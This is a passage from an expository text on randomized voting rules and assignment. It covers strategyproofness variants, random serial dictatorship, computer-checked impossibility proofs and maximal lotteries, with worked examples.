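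Some familiar types of rule can't fully use this freedom. Even-chance schemes, for example, select a set of alternatives and draw one at random, giving each the same probability. People may find such a draw easier to understand and carry out than a lottery with probabilities of 9/13 and 4/13.

The omninomination rule picks uniformly at random from all alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. It is weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient, but not score-based. Its defect is that an alternative with one first-place vote is as likely to win as an alternative with many. If 98 voters rank a first, one ranks b first and one ranks c first, each alternative wins with probability 1/3. A variant elects any alternative that more than half the voters rank first, and otherwise applies the omninomination rule. Brandt and Lederer show that this variant randomizes least among the anonymous, neutral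 and weakly strategyproof even-chance schemes that use only first choices.

Weak strategyproofness has a simple test for schemes that use only first choices. Any lie that changes the lottery must make the voter's true favourite less likely to win. If a lie changed the lottery without doing so, some voter with the same favourite would rank the alternatives that gained probability above those that lost it. Since the scheme ignores how she ranks the alternatives below her favourite, the same lie would raise her expected utility on every utility scale that fits her ranking.

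The omninomination rule doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner, and the Condorcet rule isn't ex post efficient because its uniform draw can pick a dominated alternative. With at least five alternatives and an odd number of voters, at least five, no weakly strategyproof even-chance scheme has both properties. The proof for five voters uses this profile:

- voter 1 ranks b, e, d, c, a
- voter 2 ranks a, b, c, e, d
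- voter 3 ranks e, d, c, a, b
- voter 4 ranks b, c, a, e, d
- voter 5 ranks e, d, a, b, c

The required properties force an even draw from a, b, c and e. If voter 3 instead reports d, a, e, b, c, they force an even draw from a, b, d and e. Her lie moves a 1/4 chance from c to d, which she prefers, and leaves the chances of a, b and e unchanged, so her expected utility rises on every scale consistent with her true ranking.

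A second theorem concerns pairwise schemes, which use only the majority margins between alternatives. Most rules that elect Condorcet winners are pairwise. With at least five alternatives, no neutral pairwise scheme defined for electorates of every size is both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient. The proof again leads to two even draws that differ in one alternative, where a voter can get the better draw instead of the worse one by misreporting their preferences.

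Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof scheme of any kind is both ex post efficient and certain to elect a Condorcet winner. They expect a proof to be difficult because schemes based on powers of the Copeland score come arbitrarily close to having both properties.

### Voters who know their own utilities

Weak strategyproofness protects against lies that benefit every voter with a given ranking. For any other lie, an analyst who sees only the rankings can't identify a voter who is sure to gain, but the voter herself may know that she gains. For example, under the Condorcet rule, an a-supporter who values c at 0.2 gets 0.2 if she votes honestly and 0.4 if she lies to create a cycle. Relying on weak strategyproofness means assuming that she passes up this gain because another voter with the same ranking might lose by the same lie.

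This is reasonable if she can only rank the alternatives, or if she lies only when no attitude to risk could make her regret it. For a voter who compares expected utilities, the guarantee can mean almost nothing. In the five-voter example, suppose the scheme uses the tenth power of the plurality score. If the voter who ranks c, a, b votes honestly, a and b each win with probability almost 1/2, and c wins with probability about 0.05%. If she votes for a instead, a's probability rises to about 98%. If c is worth 1 to her and b is worth 0, she gains from the lie whenever a is worth more than about 0.001, compared with 0.45 under squared plurality. As a score-based scheme gets closer to plurality, more voters have the usual reason under plurality to abandon a favourite with little support. The scheme is still weakly strategyproof because the lie gives up a small chance of the favourite winning,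 which here is 0.05%.

The gains can also be large. Suppose there are ten alternatives and the Condorcet rule would elect a voter's ninth choice, which beats her tenth by a single vote. If she swaps the two on her ballot, there is no longer a Condorcet winner, and the uniform draw gives her one of her top eight choices with probability 80%. If she values those eight at nearly 1 and the other two at nearly 0, lying raises her expected utility by nearly 0.8. She must know how the others are voting to be sure of this result, but that is true of most manipulations.

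### Honesty for particular utilities

Lederer replaces the single weaker definition with a range of them. The designer chooses a set U of utility functions, and a scheme is U-strategyproof if no voter whose utilities belong to U can gain by lying. If U contains every utility function, this is strong strategyproofness. A smaller U makes the condition easier to satisfy, but voters whose utilities fall outside it may still gain by lying.

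With three alternatives, the Condorcet rule is strategyproof for voters who value their second choice exactly halfway between their first and last. Voters who value it less than that can gain by creating a cycle, and voters who value it more can gain by breaking one. With an odd number of voters, the Condorcet rule is the only scheme that is strategyproof for voters at the midpoint and always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

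With four or more alternatives, even this narrow success disappears. Lederer proves that no scheme can always elect the Condorcet winner and be safe for a given pattern of utilities, whatever the pattern, if it applies to every ranking. The result covers any number of voters from five upwards except six and eight. Two constraints on a voter's utilities conflict:

- *Breaking a cycle.* In one profile, three voters rank x, y and z in a cycle, and each puts the first two of them at the top of her ballot and the third at the bottom. Each can make her second choice the Condorcet winner by swapping her top two, so the honest lottery must be worth at least u(2) to each, where u(2) is the utility of a second choice. Each of x, y and z is first for one voter, second for another and last for the third, so their average utility from any lottery over the three is [u(1) + u(2) + u(m)]/3. This is at least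 u(2) only if u(2) is no higher than the midpoint between u(1) and u(m). Adding other alternatives to the lottery doesn't help, because all three voters rank them below second place.
- *Creating a cycle.* In other profiles, a Condorcet winner is a voter's second-last choice, and she can create a cycle by swapping it with her last. The same averaging shows that honesty is safe only if u(m − 1) is at least as high as the midpoint.

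With three alternatives, the second choice is also the second-last, so its utility must equal the midpoint. With four or more, u(2) would have to be at most the midpoint and u(m − 1) at least the midpoint, which is impossible because u(2) is greater than u(m − 1).

A less ambitious aim is to elect an alternative for certain when nearly all voters rank it first. Lederer's first proposal does this when all but at most k voters agree, and uses the random ballot otherwise. Suppose there are 100 voters and k = 10, and that 89 voters rank x first, ten rank z first and one ranks y first, x second and z last. That one voter can guarantee that x wins by ranking it first instead. If she values y at 1 and z at 0, she gains from this when she values x at more than 1/11. The rule is therefore strategyproof only for voters who value their favourite far more than any other alternative.

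His second proposal is the variant of omninomination that elects any alternative with a majority of first-choice votes. It is strategyproof for voters whose second choice is worth no more than the average of all the alternatives. With three alternatives, this means the second choice is worth no more than the midpoint between the first and the last, however many voters there are. Partial strategyproofness, which Mennle and Seuken introduced mainly for assigning objects, likewise requires strategyproofness only for voters whose utilities drop steeply from one rank to the next. Measured from the last choice, each alternative must be worth at most a fixed fraction of the one above it. With three alternatives, the omninomination variant is partially strategyproof for a fraction of 1/2.

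Truthful voting is hardest to ensure among voters who are almost indifferent between their two favourites. If the utility gap between their first and second choices is at most 1% of the gap between their second and third, no ex post efficient scheme that is strategyproof for these voters can guarantee a 92% chance to an alternative that 90 of 100 voters rank first, whereas the random ballot guarantees 90%. Lederer also notes that the random dictatorship theorem still holds if U contains only two kinds of voter, those who care almost exclusively about their favourite and those who are nearly indifferent between two favourites but much prefer both to the rest. Assuming steep utilities therefore helps only if the designer can rule out the second kind, which is hard to justify in an election where two candidates have similar programmes.

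### The better of two draws

Another approach does not use utilities. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022), Brandt, Lederer and Warut Suksompong suppose that a voter imagines one draw from each of two lotteries and prefers the lottery more likely to give the better result. This comparison agrees with dominance wherever dominance applies, and also ranks most of the pairs of lotteries that dominance cannot rank.

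An a-supporter who considers making a cycle under the Condorcet rule compares a certain win for c with the uniform lottery. The lottery is better for her with probability 1/3 (if it yields a) and worse with probability 1/3 (if it yields b), so she has no reason to lie. If there are four alternatives and her third choice is the Condorcet winner, the uniform lottery is better with probability 1/2 and worse with probability 1/4, so she prefers the cycle. Lederer reports that this comparison, too, leads to a far-reaching impossibility for schemes that always elect the Condorcet winner.

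The comparison assumes that a voter cares how often she does better but not by how much. It can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a voter ranks five alternatives. Lottery A yields her third choice for certain, B yields her first with probability 2/5 and her fourth with probability 3/5, and C yields her second with probability 3/5 and her fifth with probability 2/5. She does better under A than under B with probability 3/5, under B than under C with probability 16/25, and under C than under A with probability 3/5. The comparison therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. No assignment of utilities could produce this cycle, so a voter who maximizes expected utility can't always follow the comparison.

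### Small gains

Approximate strategyproofness, which Birrell and Pass used for voting, lets voters have any utilities but limits how much they can gain by lying. It scales each voter's utilities from 0 for her last choice to 1 for her first. A scheme is ε-strategyproof if no lie raises a voter's expected utility by more than ε, so ε is a share of the largest possible gain. Gains on this scale can't be compared between voters, since one voter may care far more about the election than another.

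Mennle and Seuken proved that ε equals the largest amount by which any lie can raise the probability that a voter gets one of her top r choices, for any r, so an analyst can find it without considering utilities. For the Condorcet rule, ε is 1/3 with three alternatives and 0.8 with ten. With three, a voter who lies to create a cycle can raise her chance of getting her first choice from 0 to 1/3, and a voter who lies to break a cycle can raise her chance of getting her first or second choice from 2/3 to 1.

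A small ε doesn't imply weak strategyproofness. Suppose three voters use the random ballot 99% of the time and otherwise use the veto rule, which draws evenly from the alternatives with the fewest last places. A voter who lies about their second and last choices doesn't change the random ballot's result but can improve the veto rule's result on every scale. The mixture is therefore not weakly strategyproof, although no voter can gain more than 0.005. It is a good choice if voters ignore tiny gains, but a bad one if they take any risk-free gain.

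Mennle and Seuken also computed how well a scheme can perform at each ε. They measure performance by the scheme's deficit, the most it falls short of a goal at any profile. If the goal is to elect the alternative with the largest share of first-choice votes, the random ballot for three voters and three alternatives has a deficit of 1/9. The worst case is a two-to-one split, where the largest share is 2/3 and the winner's expected share is 5/9. Plurality with random tie-breaking has no deficit, but its ε is 1/3. The best schemes in between are mixtures of these two, so allowing an ε of 1/6 halves the deficit to 1/18.

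For the goal of electing the alternative with the fewest last places, the best strategyproof scheme is the random pair, and the veto rule with random tie-breaking has an ε of 1/2. Mixing the two isn't optimal here. The best possible schemes change form at ε = 1/21 and ε = 1/12, and the computer-generated lotteries at these points have no simple interpretation. For any goal that the method covers, the first small increase in ε reduces the deficit at least as fast as any later one. A designer who finds that a little manipulability brings little benefit therefore need not consider allowing more.

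The trade-off seems to ease in larger groups. Mennle and Seuken computed it for up to 18 voters and three alternatives, and conjecture that in large electorates nearly strategyproof schemes can almost perfectly achieve either goal. Under squared plurality, for example, one voter's lie has less effect in a larger group. In the five-voter example, voting for a instead of c raised the chance of a or c by about 0.137. If twenty voters cast each of the five ballots, the same lie by one voter raises it by only about 0.005.

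The limit on ε applies to one voter's lie at a time. If all twenty c-supporters vote for a, the vote shares are the same as after the single lie in the small group, and the chance that a or c wins rises by 0.137, as it did there. A voter who ignores a gain of half a percent may still follow a party that asks all its supporters to vote for a.

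## Ties, random serial dictatorship and the conflict with efficiency

Most of the results so far assume that voters rank the alternatives without ties. If ballots may contain ties, the random ballot rule does not always determine a winner, because the ballot it draws may have several first choices.

An obvious remedy is to choose among those first choices at random. Suppose the two b-supporters in the five-voter example become indifferent between b and c but still rank a last. Drawing a ballot and then drawing evenly from its first choices gives a 2/5, b 1/5 and c 2/5. When ballots contain ties, x Pareto-dominates y if no voter ranks y above x and at least one ranks x above y. Here c dominates b, because two voters are indifferent between them and the other three prefer c. The remedy isn't ex post efficient, since it can still choose b.

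Random serial dictatorship lets the other voters break the tie instead. In this profile they all choose c over b, so the lottery becomes 2/5 on a and 3/5 on c.

### How the rule works

The rule has four steps:

1. Put the voters in a random order, with every order equally likely.
2. The first voter keeps her favourite alternatives and removes the rest.
3. Each later voter keeps her favourites among the alternatives that remain.
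4. If several alternatives remain at the end, draw one of them evenly. Every voter is indifferent between them.

Gibbard's example of a dictator with a "prime henchman" works in a similar way, but with a fixed order and only two voters. In their paper on extending random dictatorship to ties, Brandl and colleagues use a profile with four voters, in which curly brackets mark ties:

- voter 1 ranks {a, c}, b, d
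- voter 2 ranks {b, d}, a, c
- voter 3 ranks a, d, b, c
- voter 4 ranks b, c, a, d

Each voter comes first with probability 1/4. If voter 1 comes first, she narrows the choice to a and c, and the next voter decides between them. Voters 2 and 3 would choose a, and voter 4 would choose c.

| First voter | Alternatives left | Next voter's choice | Probability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | a (voters 2, 3) or c (voter 4) | a 2/12, c 1/12 |
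| 2 | b, d | b (voters 1, 4) or d (voter 3) | b 2/12, d 1/12 |
| 3 | a | none | a 3/12 |
| 4 | b | none | b 3/12 |

The lottery is therefore a 5/12, b 5/12, c 1/12, d 1/12.

Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof in Gibbard's strong sense. For any given order, the earlier voters determine the set of alternatives a voter can choose from, and her ballot doesn't affect this set. If she votes honestly, the winner is one of her favourites in the set, whatever the later voters do. Lying can't give her a better winner, because the winner still comes from the same set. The order doesn't depend on the ballots, so the rule is a mixture of strategyproof rules with fixed weights, which is also strategyproof.

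The rule is also ex post efficient. Suppose x Pareto-dominates y. Every voter likes x at least as much as y, so a voter who keeps y also keeps x. This means x remains as long as y does, and the first voter who ranks x above y removes y if it is still there.

If every voter has a single favourite, the first voter in the order leaves only one alternative, and the rule is the random ballot.

### Assigning rooms and school places

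Ties are unavoidable when a group has to decide who gets which object. Brandl and colleagues, in their paper on SMT solving, describe how to treat this as a vote. The alternatives are the complete assignments, and each person is indifferent between all assignments that give her the same object. With four people and four rooms, there are 24 assignments, and each person's ballot has four tied groups of six, even if she ranks the rooms without ties. In this setting, random serial dictatorship means that people take turns in a random order, and each picks her favourite room among those left.

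In *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) name school choice, student housing and public housing as typical applications. In such cases, payments are often unavailable or undesirable, and people report only a ranking.

Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez, and independently Donald Knuth, showed that assigning rooms at random and then letting people trade them gives each person the same chance of getting each room as letting people choose in a random order. In each round of trading, everyone points to the owner of her favourite remaining room. When people form a closed circle, each takes the room of the person she points to and leaves.

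Random serial dictatorship is easy to carry out, but its probabilities are hard to calculate. Twenty people can choose in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, which is too many to go through. Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023) report in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* that Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013) and Saban and Sethuraman (2015) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given person has any chance of getting a given object. No efficient method is therefore known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Calculating the exact probability is at least as hard, because it would also answer this question.

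Simulation is a practical substitute. With 10,000 random orders, the standard error of each estimated probability is at most half a percentage point. But a simulation can miss a very small chance, so it can't prove to an applicant that her chance was zero.

### Is it the only such rule?

For assignment, random serial dictatorship satisfies ex post efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals (people with the same ranking get the same lottery over objects). If no other rule satisfied all three, this uniqueness result would be a counterpart to the random dictatorship theorem and a strong argument for the rule.

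Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proved that random serial dictatorship is the only such rule for three people and three objects. Brandt, Greger and Romen tried to settle larger cases by computer. They replaced efficiency and strategyproofness with weaker conditions that can be written as linear equations, with one unknown for each person's chance of getting each object at each profile. If the equations have a single solution, random serial dictatorship is the only such rule. There are 1,944 unknowns for three people, about 5.3 million for four and 622 billion for five.

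Early versions of the paper reported that a program had proved uniqueness for up to five people, but Brandt and colleagues withdrew the claim because they doubted that the program was correct. The claim was false for five people. Christian Basteck and Lars Ehlers later constructed other rules that have all three properties whenever there are at least five people and at least five objects.

Ben Zaquen and Holzman completed the classification. Random serial dictatorship is the only rule with the three properties when there are at most three people and any number of objects, or exactly four people and four objects. In every other case, other rules also have these properties. To construct such rules, Ben Zaquen and Holzman write random serial dictatorship as an average of copies of one efficient and strategyproof rule, with the people's roles exchanged between copies. They then change that rule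 at a few carefully chosen profiles and average again.

Other sets of conditions are satisfied only by this rule. Basteck replaces strategyproofness with the monotonicity condition described earlier, applied to lotteries over complete assignments, where monotonicity and strategyproofness are no longer equivalent. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan use a stricter kind of strategyproofness for procedures in which, roughly, people take turns to pick an object or pass.

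### Inefficient before the draw

Random serial dictatorship never produces an assignment that everyone would agree to change, but everyone may still prefer a different lottery before the draw. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed this for people who rank the objects strictly. Consider four people and four rooms:

- two people rank a, b, c, d
- two people rank b, a, d, c

The first two people to choose always take a and b. A person gets her favourite if she chooses first. If she chooses second, she gets it unless the other person with her ranking chose first, so her chance is 2/3. Her total chance of getting her favourite is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. She gets her second choice only if she chooses second after the other person with her ranking, which has probability 1/12. The same reasoning applies to the other two rooms.

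An alternative is to toss a coin within each pair. The winner in the first pair gets a and the loser gets c, while the winner in the second pair gets b and the loser gets d.

| Each person's chance of her | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| A coin toss within each pair | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

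Under the coin tosses, each person's chance of getting her first choice rises from 5/12 to 1/2, and her chance of avoiding her last choice rises from 11/12 to 1. Her chance of getting one of her top two choices stays at 1/2. All four people therefore prefer the coin tosses, whatever their utilities.

Each person has some chance of a room that suits the other pair better. If two people with the same ranking choose first, the second takes the other pair's favourite. After that, no exchange can help everyone, because the second person likes her own room more than either of the other pair's rooms. Before the draw, however, the pair that prefers a could exchange their chances of b for the other pair's chances of a, and all four would gain.

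The four-voter profile has the same defect, because all the voters prefer an even draw between a and b to the lottery 5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12. The defect can also occur when voters only approve or disapprove of each alternative. In an example by Echenique and colleagues, five voters approve {a, c}, {b, d}, {a, d}, {a} and {b, c}. Random serial dictatorship gives probability 7/15 to a, 1/5 to b, and 1/6 each to c and d. Moving c's probability to a and d's to b raises the fourth voter's chance of an approved alternative from 7/15 to 19/30 and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

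Such failures are the norm in large assignment problems. Every efficient assignment results from some order of choice, so random serial dictatorship gives each one a positive probability. Whether a lottery is SD-efficient depends only on which outcomes have positive probability. The rule is therefore SD-efficient at a profile only if every ex post efficient lottery is. According to Echenique and colleagues, Mihai Manea found in 2009 that the fraction of profiles where the rule is SD-efficient approaches zero as the numbers of people and objects grow. His result does not measure how much people lose from the inefficiency.

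### The price of removing the inefficiency

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed the probabilistic serial rule as an alternative. It treats each room as a cake of size one. Everyone eats at the same speed, starting with her favourite room and moving on to her next available choice when it runs out. Each person's probability of getting a room is the share of it she has eaten after one unit of time. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann shows that some lottery over complete assignments gives everyone exactly these probabilities.

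In the example, the first pair finishes a and the second pair finishes b after half a unit of time, and each pair then shares its third choice. This gives the same result as the coin tosses. The rule is always SD-efficient, and nobody prefers another person's lottery to her own.

But it is only weakly strategyproof. Suppose the second pair ranks b, d, a, c instead, which leaves the honest result unchanged. If one member of the first pair claims that b is her favourite, she eats a third of b before it runs out. The other member of her pair has eaten a third of a by then, and the two share the rest, so she also gets a third of a. She spends the remaining time on c.

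| Her chance of | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ranking | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Claiming b is her favourite | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a worth 1 to her and c worth 0, she gains from the lie if b is worth more than 1/2.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that, with four or more people and as many objects, no assignment rule satisfies all three of equal treatment of equals, SD-efficiency and strong strategyproofness. Kasajima showed in 2013 that this remains true if everyone has single-peaked preferences over the objects. Chang and Chun showed in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have single-peaked preferences* (2016) that the three properties are incompatible even if everyone also has the same favourite object.

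The probabilistic serial rule shows that the theorem depends on strong strategyproofness, at least if people rank the objects strictly. Akshay-Kumar Katta and Jay Sethuraman proved in 2006 that if people can be indifferent between objects, no rule can combine even weak strategyproofness with SD-efficiency and the guarantee that nobody prefers another person's lottery.

### Ties make lying easier in votes

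Ties also cause problems for the weakly strategyproof voting rules from the previous section. Suppose a sixth voter, who ranks c, a, b, joins the five-voter example, and one of the a-supporters is indifferent between b and c. Then c beats b by 3 to 2 and a by 4 to 2, so the Condorcet rule elects c. If the indifferent a-supporter claims to prefer b to c, b and c tie 3 to 3, so there is no Condorcet winner and the rule picks one of the three alternatives at random.

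When she preferred c to b, this lie risked getting her b instead of c. Now it does her no harm, and it raises her chance of a from 0 to 1/3. She gains under every utility function that fits her ranking, so the Condorcet rule is no longer even weakly strategyproof. Brandt and Lederer report a 2015 result by Brandt that no weakly strategyproof scheme can always elect the Condorcet winner when ballots may contain ties.

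Even-chance schemes, which select a set of alternatives and draw the winner from it with equal probability, also do badly. Brandt and Lederer prove that with at least three voters and three alternatives, every such scheme that is ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof on ballots with ties always elects a favourite of one fixed voter or of one of two fixed voters. No anonymous even-chance scheme can therefore meet both conditions in these cases. The result does not apply to random serial dictatorship because its probabilities can be unequal.

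Random serial dictatorship is not SD-efficient. In their paper on extending random dictatorship, Brandl and colleagues show that, with at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous, neutral and weakly strategyproof scheme can be SD-efficient if it agrees with the random ballot whenever each voter has a single favourite.

In the last step of the proof, the four voters' rankings are c, {a, b}, d; b, {a, c}, d; a, d, {b, c}; and b, c, a, d. Each voter has a single favourite, so the lottery must give a 1/4, b 1/2 and c 1/4. But if the fourth voter claims to be indifferent between b and c, the other conditions force an even draw between those two. She gains from this false report because her chance of b stays at 1/2 while her chance of getting b or c rises from 3/4 to 1.

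Brandl and colleagues, in their paper on SMT solving, then removed the requirement to agree with the random ballot:

*With at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral scheme for ballots with ties is both SD-efficient and weakly strategyproof.*

The theorem holds only if ballots can contain ties, because without ties the random ballot satisfies all four conditions. It also requires at least four alternatives, since random serial dictatorship is SD-efficient with three. The theorem doesn't extend to the assignment of objects that people rank strictly, where the probabilistic serial rule treats people and objects symmetrically and satisfies both efficiency and weak strategyproofness. Ballots in that setting have a special pattern of ties that excludes many of the profiles used in the proof.

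### Finding the proof with a solver

Brandl and colleagues found their proof with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical conditions involving numbers can all be true at once. They treated each alternative's probability at each profile as an unknown number and wrote four kinds of conditions:

- *Lotteries.* The probabilities at each profile are at least zero and sum to one.
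- *Symmetry.* If renaming the voters and alternatives turns a profile into itself, any alternatives that exchange places have equal probabilities.
- *Strategyproofness.* For each voter and each lie, the new lottery doesn't strictly dominate the honest one.
- *Efficiency.* If a set of alternatives can't all have positive probability in an SD-efficient lottery, at least one of them has probability zero.

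The efficiency condition can be checked because whether a lottery is SD-efficient depends only on which alternatives it gives positive probability. Suppose lottery q is better than lottery p for everyone. Then adding a small multiple of q − p also improves any other lottery that gives positive probability to every alternative that p does. The researchers could therefore use a linear program to test each set of alternatives in advance, instead of having the solver compare infinitely many lotteries.

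The search started from a profile with four voters:

- voter 1 ranks {a, c}, {b, d}
- voter 2 ranks {b, d}, {a, c}
- voter 3 ranks {a, d}, b, c
- voter 4 ranks {b, c}, a, d

Exchanging a with b and c with d turns voter 1's ballot into voter 2's and voter 3's into voter 4's, and vice versa. By symmetry, a and b must have the same probability, and so must c and d. An even draw from c and d is worse for voters 3 and 4 than an even draw from a and b, and no better for voters 1 and 2, so efficiency requires that c or d have probability zero. Since c and d have the same probability, both must have zero, which leaves a and b with 1/2 each. Random serial dictatorship instead gives a and b 7/24 each and c and d 5/24 each.

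Four alternatives allow 75 rankings with ties, so four voters can produce 75⁴ = 31,640,625 profiles. Treating profiles as the same if they differ only in the names of voters and alternatives reduces the number to 60,865, which was still too many for the solver. Brandl and colleagues therefore considered only profiles reachable from the starting profile by a few small lies. They measured the size of a lie by adding 1 for each pair of alternatives where it made or broke a tie and 2 for each pair where it reversed a preference. When they allowed four successive lies of sizes up to 1, 2, 1 and 2, the solver found within minutes that the conditions were contradictory. With three lies of sizes up to 1, 2 and 2, the conditions were still compatible. The result is slightly stronger than the theorem because it excludes even schemes that are protected only against small lies.

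A solver's report of a contradiction doesn't show why the conditions conflict, and the conflict could have come from a mistake in the program that wrote them. The researchers first had the solver extract an unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that contradict one another but become compatible if any one is removed. The core had 94 conditions on 47 profiles, not counting those that define lotteries. Four solvers confirmed the contradiction. The program also reproduced earlier results, including Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem.

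They then turned the core into a proof of about 400 lines for Isabelle/HOL, a program that breaks a proof into small logical steps and checks each one. The program also checked the definitions, the derivation of the conditions and the extension to larger groups, so a reader doesn't have to trust the solver or the program that produced its input. The withdrawn claim about assignment for five people had no comparable check.

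### A shorter proof

Few people could check an argument about 47 profiles by hand. Brandt and Lederer (2024) found a proof under two pages long that uses 13 profiles, or ten if those that differ only by names count as one. The proof repeatedly uses profiles where symmetry and efficiency force an even draw between two alternatives, as in the solver's starting profile.

One step uses two of these profiles to force a single winner. The four voters rank:

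- {a, b}, {c, d}
- {c, d}, {a, b}
- {b, c}, d, a
- {b, d}, c, a

If the third voter reports {a, c}, b, d instead, symmetry and efficiency force an even draw from b and c, her two favourites. She must therefore be certain of getting b or c when she reports honestly, since otherwise she would gain by lying. Similarly, the fourth voter can force an even draw from b and d by reporting {a, d}, b, c, so she must be certain of getting b or d. Both conditions hold only if b wins with probability one.

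From there, three voters change their ballots one after another. A separate chain of five changes shows that only b or c can win at the profile these three voters reach, and strategyproofness then implies that b wins there with probability 1. The following table starts at that profile.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {b, c}, d, a | d, {a, b}, c | b, a, {c, d} | c, d, {a, b} | b 1 |
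| {b, c}, d, a | d, {a, b}, c | {a, b}, {c, d} | c, d, {a, b} | b 1 |
| {b, c}, d, a | d, {a, b}, c | {a, b}, {c, d} | {c, d}, {a, b} | b 1 |
| {b, c}, d, a | {a, d}, b, c | {a, b}, {c, d} | {c, d}, {a, b} | b 1/2, d 1/2 |

In the second row, b Pareto-dominates a, so a can't win. If c or d had a chance of winning, voter 3 could return to her ballot in the first row and get b, one of her favourites, for certain. So b must win for certain in the second row. In the third row, a is still dominated. If c or d had a chance there, voter 4 would gain by switching from her ballot in the second row to her ballot in the third, since b is one of her last choices. So b must win for certain in the third row too.

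The last row is another profile where symmetry and efficiency force an even draw. If voter 2's true ranking is d, {a, b}, c, reporting it honestly gives the third row, where b wins for certain. If she instead claims that a is as good as d, she moves to the last row, where b and her favourite, d, each win with probability 1/2. She gains under any utilities that match her true ranking, which contradicts weak strategyproofness.

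### From four voters to any number

Brandl and colleagues prove the theorem for four voters and four alternatives, then extend it to larger numbers of either by showing that a scheme for any larger case would provide one for the smaller case.

Suppose a scheme for 100 voters and ten alternatives satisfied all four conditions. Four voters with four alternatives could use it by adding six alternatives, which they all rank tied for last, and 96 voters who are indifferent between all ten. An SD-efficient lottery can't give the added alternatives any chance of winning, because the four original voters like them less than the others and the added voters are indifferent, so the result is a lottery over the original four. Any beneficial lie or better lottery in the small group would also be one in the large group, where the conditions rule it out. The small group would therefore have a scheme that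 satisfies all four conditions, which the proof has shown to be impossible.

This method relies on ties because a voter who must rank all the alternatives strictly can't be neutral.

Brandl and colleagues use only part of the neutrality condition in their proof, and they don't know whether the theorem still holds without it. The other three conditions are necessary. A serial dictatorship with a fixed order satisfies every condition except anonymity, and random serial dictatorship satisfies every condition except SD-efficiency. Maximal lotteries, which are based on majority margins, satisfy every condition except strategyproofness.

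## Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries are SD-efficient even when ballots contain ties, and they always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, but voters can sometimes gain by lying. Under random serial dictatorship, no voter can gain by lying, but the rule can return a lottery that everyone would like to exchange for another.

### Majority margins as a game

The majority margin of x over y is

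M(x, y) = (number of voters who prefer x to y) − (number who prefer y to x).

The margins for all pairs form the majority-margin matrix. In the five-voter example, two voters rank a, c, b, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b, which gives:

| Margin of row over column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| b | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To compare two lotteries p and q, imagine drawing one alternative from each, independently, and holding a majority vote between them. The expected majority margin is the average result:

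M(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y), summed over all x and y.

A lottery p is maximal if M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) call such lotteries "probabilistic Condorcet winners" in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. Every profile has a maximal lottery, even though some profiles have no Condorcet winner.

The proof treats the matrix as a game. Two parties each choose an alternative as their platform, without seeing the other's choice, and each wants to win the majority vote between the platforms by as many votes as possible. One party's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. A lottery is a way of choosing a platform at random. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, there is a number v such that the first party has a lottery that guarantees it an expected margin of at least v, and the second party has one that guarantees it at least −v.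 Both parties face the same game, so they can guarantee themselves the same amount. Hence v = −v, so v = 0, and the lottery that guarantees an expected margin of at least zero is maximal.

It is enough to check p against single alternatives, because M(p, q) is an average of p's margins against the alternatives in q. The maximal lotteries are therefore the solutions of

p(x) ≥ 0 for every x, Σ p(x) = 1, and Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y,

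where both sums run over x. These conditions form a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The probabilities of random serial dictatorship, by contrast, are hard to calculate.

Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997 that there is exactly one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd and nobody reports ties. With an even number there can be several, so the rule needs a way to pick one. For example, if two voters disagree about two alternatives, every lottery over those alternatives is maximal.

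### A Condorcet winner and a cycle

In the five-voter example, row c of the matrix has no negative entry, so electing c with certainty is maximal. No other lottery is maximal, because any lottery that gives a or b a positive probability loses to c by an expected margin of p(a) + p(b). The same reasoning applies to every profile with a Condorcet winner.

Now suppose the two a-supporters move c to the bottom and report a, b, c. Then a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 1. For a cycle like this, the linear program requires:

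- against a: p(c) · M(c, a) ≥ p(b) · M(a, b)
- against b: p(a) · M(a, b) ≥ p(c) · M(b, c)
- against c: p(b) · M(b, c) ≥ p(a) · M(c, a)

All three hold with equality if each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = M(b, c) : M(c, a) : M(a, b).

Here the ratio is 3 : 1 : 1, so the lottery assigns probability 3/5 to a and 1/5 each to b and c. Alternative a gets the highest probability because c, the only alternative that beats it, loses to b by a large margin.

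### Rediscoveries and variants

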